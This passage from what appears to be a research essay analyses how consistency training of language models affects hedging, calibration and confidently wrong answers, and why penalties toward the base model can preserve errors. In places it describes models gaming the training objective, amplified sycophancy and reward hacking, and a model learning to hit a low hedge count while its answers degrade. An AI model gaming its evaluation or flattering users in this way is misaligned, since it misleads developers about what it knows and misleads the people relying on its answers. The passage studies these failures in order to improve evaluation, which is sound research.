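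Many consistency methods train a model on text it generated itself, and the model can pick up the style of that text along with the answers. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) show how much that style can vary. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solve mathematics problems with and without a worked solution in the prompt. The model used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 182 times per response without the solution and about 9 times with it.

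Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses, either unaided or written with a solution. The original model's accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition was 54.8%. It fell to 51.0% after training on the unaided responses and to 20.2% after training on those written with a solution. Kim and colleagues attribute the larger fall to the loss of expressed uncertainty, although those responses were also about a sixth as long as the unaided ones.

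Training on self-generated text can also make such words more common. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) reports that their frequency generally rose under one such method, ranging from 14 to 23 per 1,000 tokens, but stayed between 12 and 14 under another. Both studies counted words in the model's reasoning, so neither shows whether its final answers became more or less hedged.

The best test for copied style is to train a control copy of the model on its own unselected answers. If the control produces as many new hedges as the consistency-trained model, the model probably copied them. If it produces fewer, the researcher can count hedges in the selected and unselected answers. When the selected answers contain more hedges, the new hedging involves both gaming and copying, because the objective favored hedged text and the model then learned from it.

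### Questions without an answer key

The counting argument depends on the base model being calibrated on the questions under study. Researchers can check this only where they have correct answers. Developers often use consistency training because they lack correct answers, and on those questions researchers have to assume that the base model is calibrated.

The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues also requires pretraining to have found the easy improvements on each set of questions, not just across the pretraining text as a whole. They consider this plausible when the questions resemble a reasonably large part of that text. It is less plausible for unusual or newly invented questions, or for problems no one has solved.

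Moon's results show that good calibration on one set of questions does not guarantee good calibration on another. Moon asked models whether their own answers were correct and used labeled trivia questions to convert their replies into probabilities. On a different set of factual questions, the models answered whenever this probability exceeded 75%. They answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had always abstained. When Moon reversed the two sets, the probabilities were too low instead. Moon tested instruction-tuned models and used a different measure of confidence, so base models may do better.

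If the base model were right on only 80% of the unlabeled questions instead of 95%, all 200 new hedges could be on wrong answers. Experts could check a random sample of the questions, and the researcher could include forecasts whose outcomes will soon be known. Both methods test calibration only on questions that someone can eventually answer.

### Firm answers that are wrong

A search for new hedges also misses a model that has become confidently wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecasts are perfectly coherent and contain no hedges.

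Consistency training may even favor errors of this kind. In Africa and Mani's experiments, it tended to amplify sycophancy, where the labels from a smaller and a larger model differed only about a tenth as much as they did on reward hacking. Training for agreement would also create little pressure to change a wrong answer that a model gives every time, since its answers already agree.

Researchers should therefore count switches from one firm answer to another, as well as changes from firm answers to hedges. By the same counting rule, if the model switches to a different firm answer on 200 of the 1,000 base-confident questions, at least about 150 of those switches replace a correct answer. When a question has only one correct answer, the replacement must be wrong. 150 such errors are stronger evidence of harm than 150 hedges, because no threshold could make a wrong answer appropriate.

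Questions about invented people and places can also reveal false certainty, because a model has no basis for a confident answer unless the prompt provides one. On Dragonevskiy's informativeness measure, which runs from 0 to 1, SmolLM3-3B scored 0.34 to 0.48 higher on claims about the real world than on claims about fictional things. If consistency training removes such a gap by making the model certain about fictional things, the model's confidence becomes less meaningful, even if it never hedges.

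### Turning the comparison into a training target

A developer who finds many new hedges might respond by penalizing the model during training for departing from its base model. Staying close to the starting point can prevent collapse. In the mathematics experiment in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, sampling only from the latest round's context sometimes made the answers collapse. Drawing half of the samples from the original context reduced collapse and gave more consistent results.

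But the penalty protects the base model's wrong answers as strongly as its right ones. In one common form, training maximizes the reward minus β times the model's divergence from the base model. At the optimum, the odds between two answers equal the base model's odds multiplied by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between their rewards. If the base model gives a myth a probability of 95% and the truth 5%, the odds are 19 to 1, so the truth needs a reward β × ln 19, or about 2.9β, higher than the myth's to become equally likely. The same gap applies when the 95% answer is correct and the 5% answer is false. Among the 1,000 base-confident questions, the penalty would help preserve about 950 correct answers and 50 errors.

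The penalty would also undermine the test. If the developer penalizes hedges on base-confident questions, the model may drop the word "probably" while its sampled answers become less consistent. It may also stop hedging on the penalized questions but keep hedging on others. A low number of new hedges would then be poor evidence that the model had kept its knowledge, because the model would have been trained to produce that low number.

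A general penalty on departures from the base model causes a milder version of the same problem. If the penalty is strong enough, the trained model will hardly differ from the base model, so finding few new hedges would show only that training had changed little. A developer who needs such a penalty can set aside some questions that are never used to train the model or to choose the penalty's strength. Some of these should have known answers, including some that the base model confidently gets wrong, so the developer can check whether the penalty is preserving errors.
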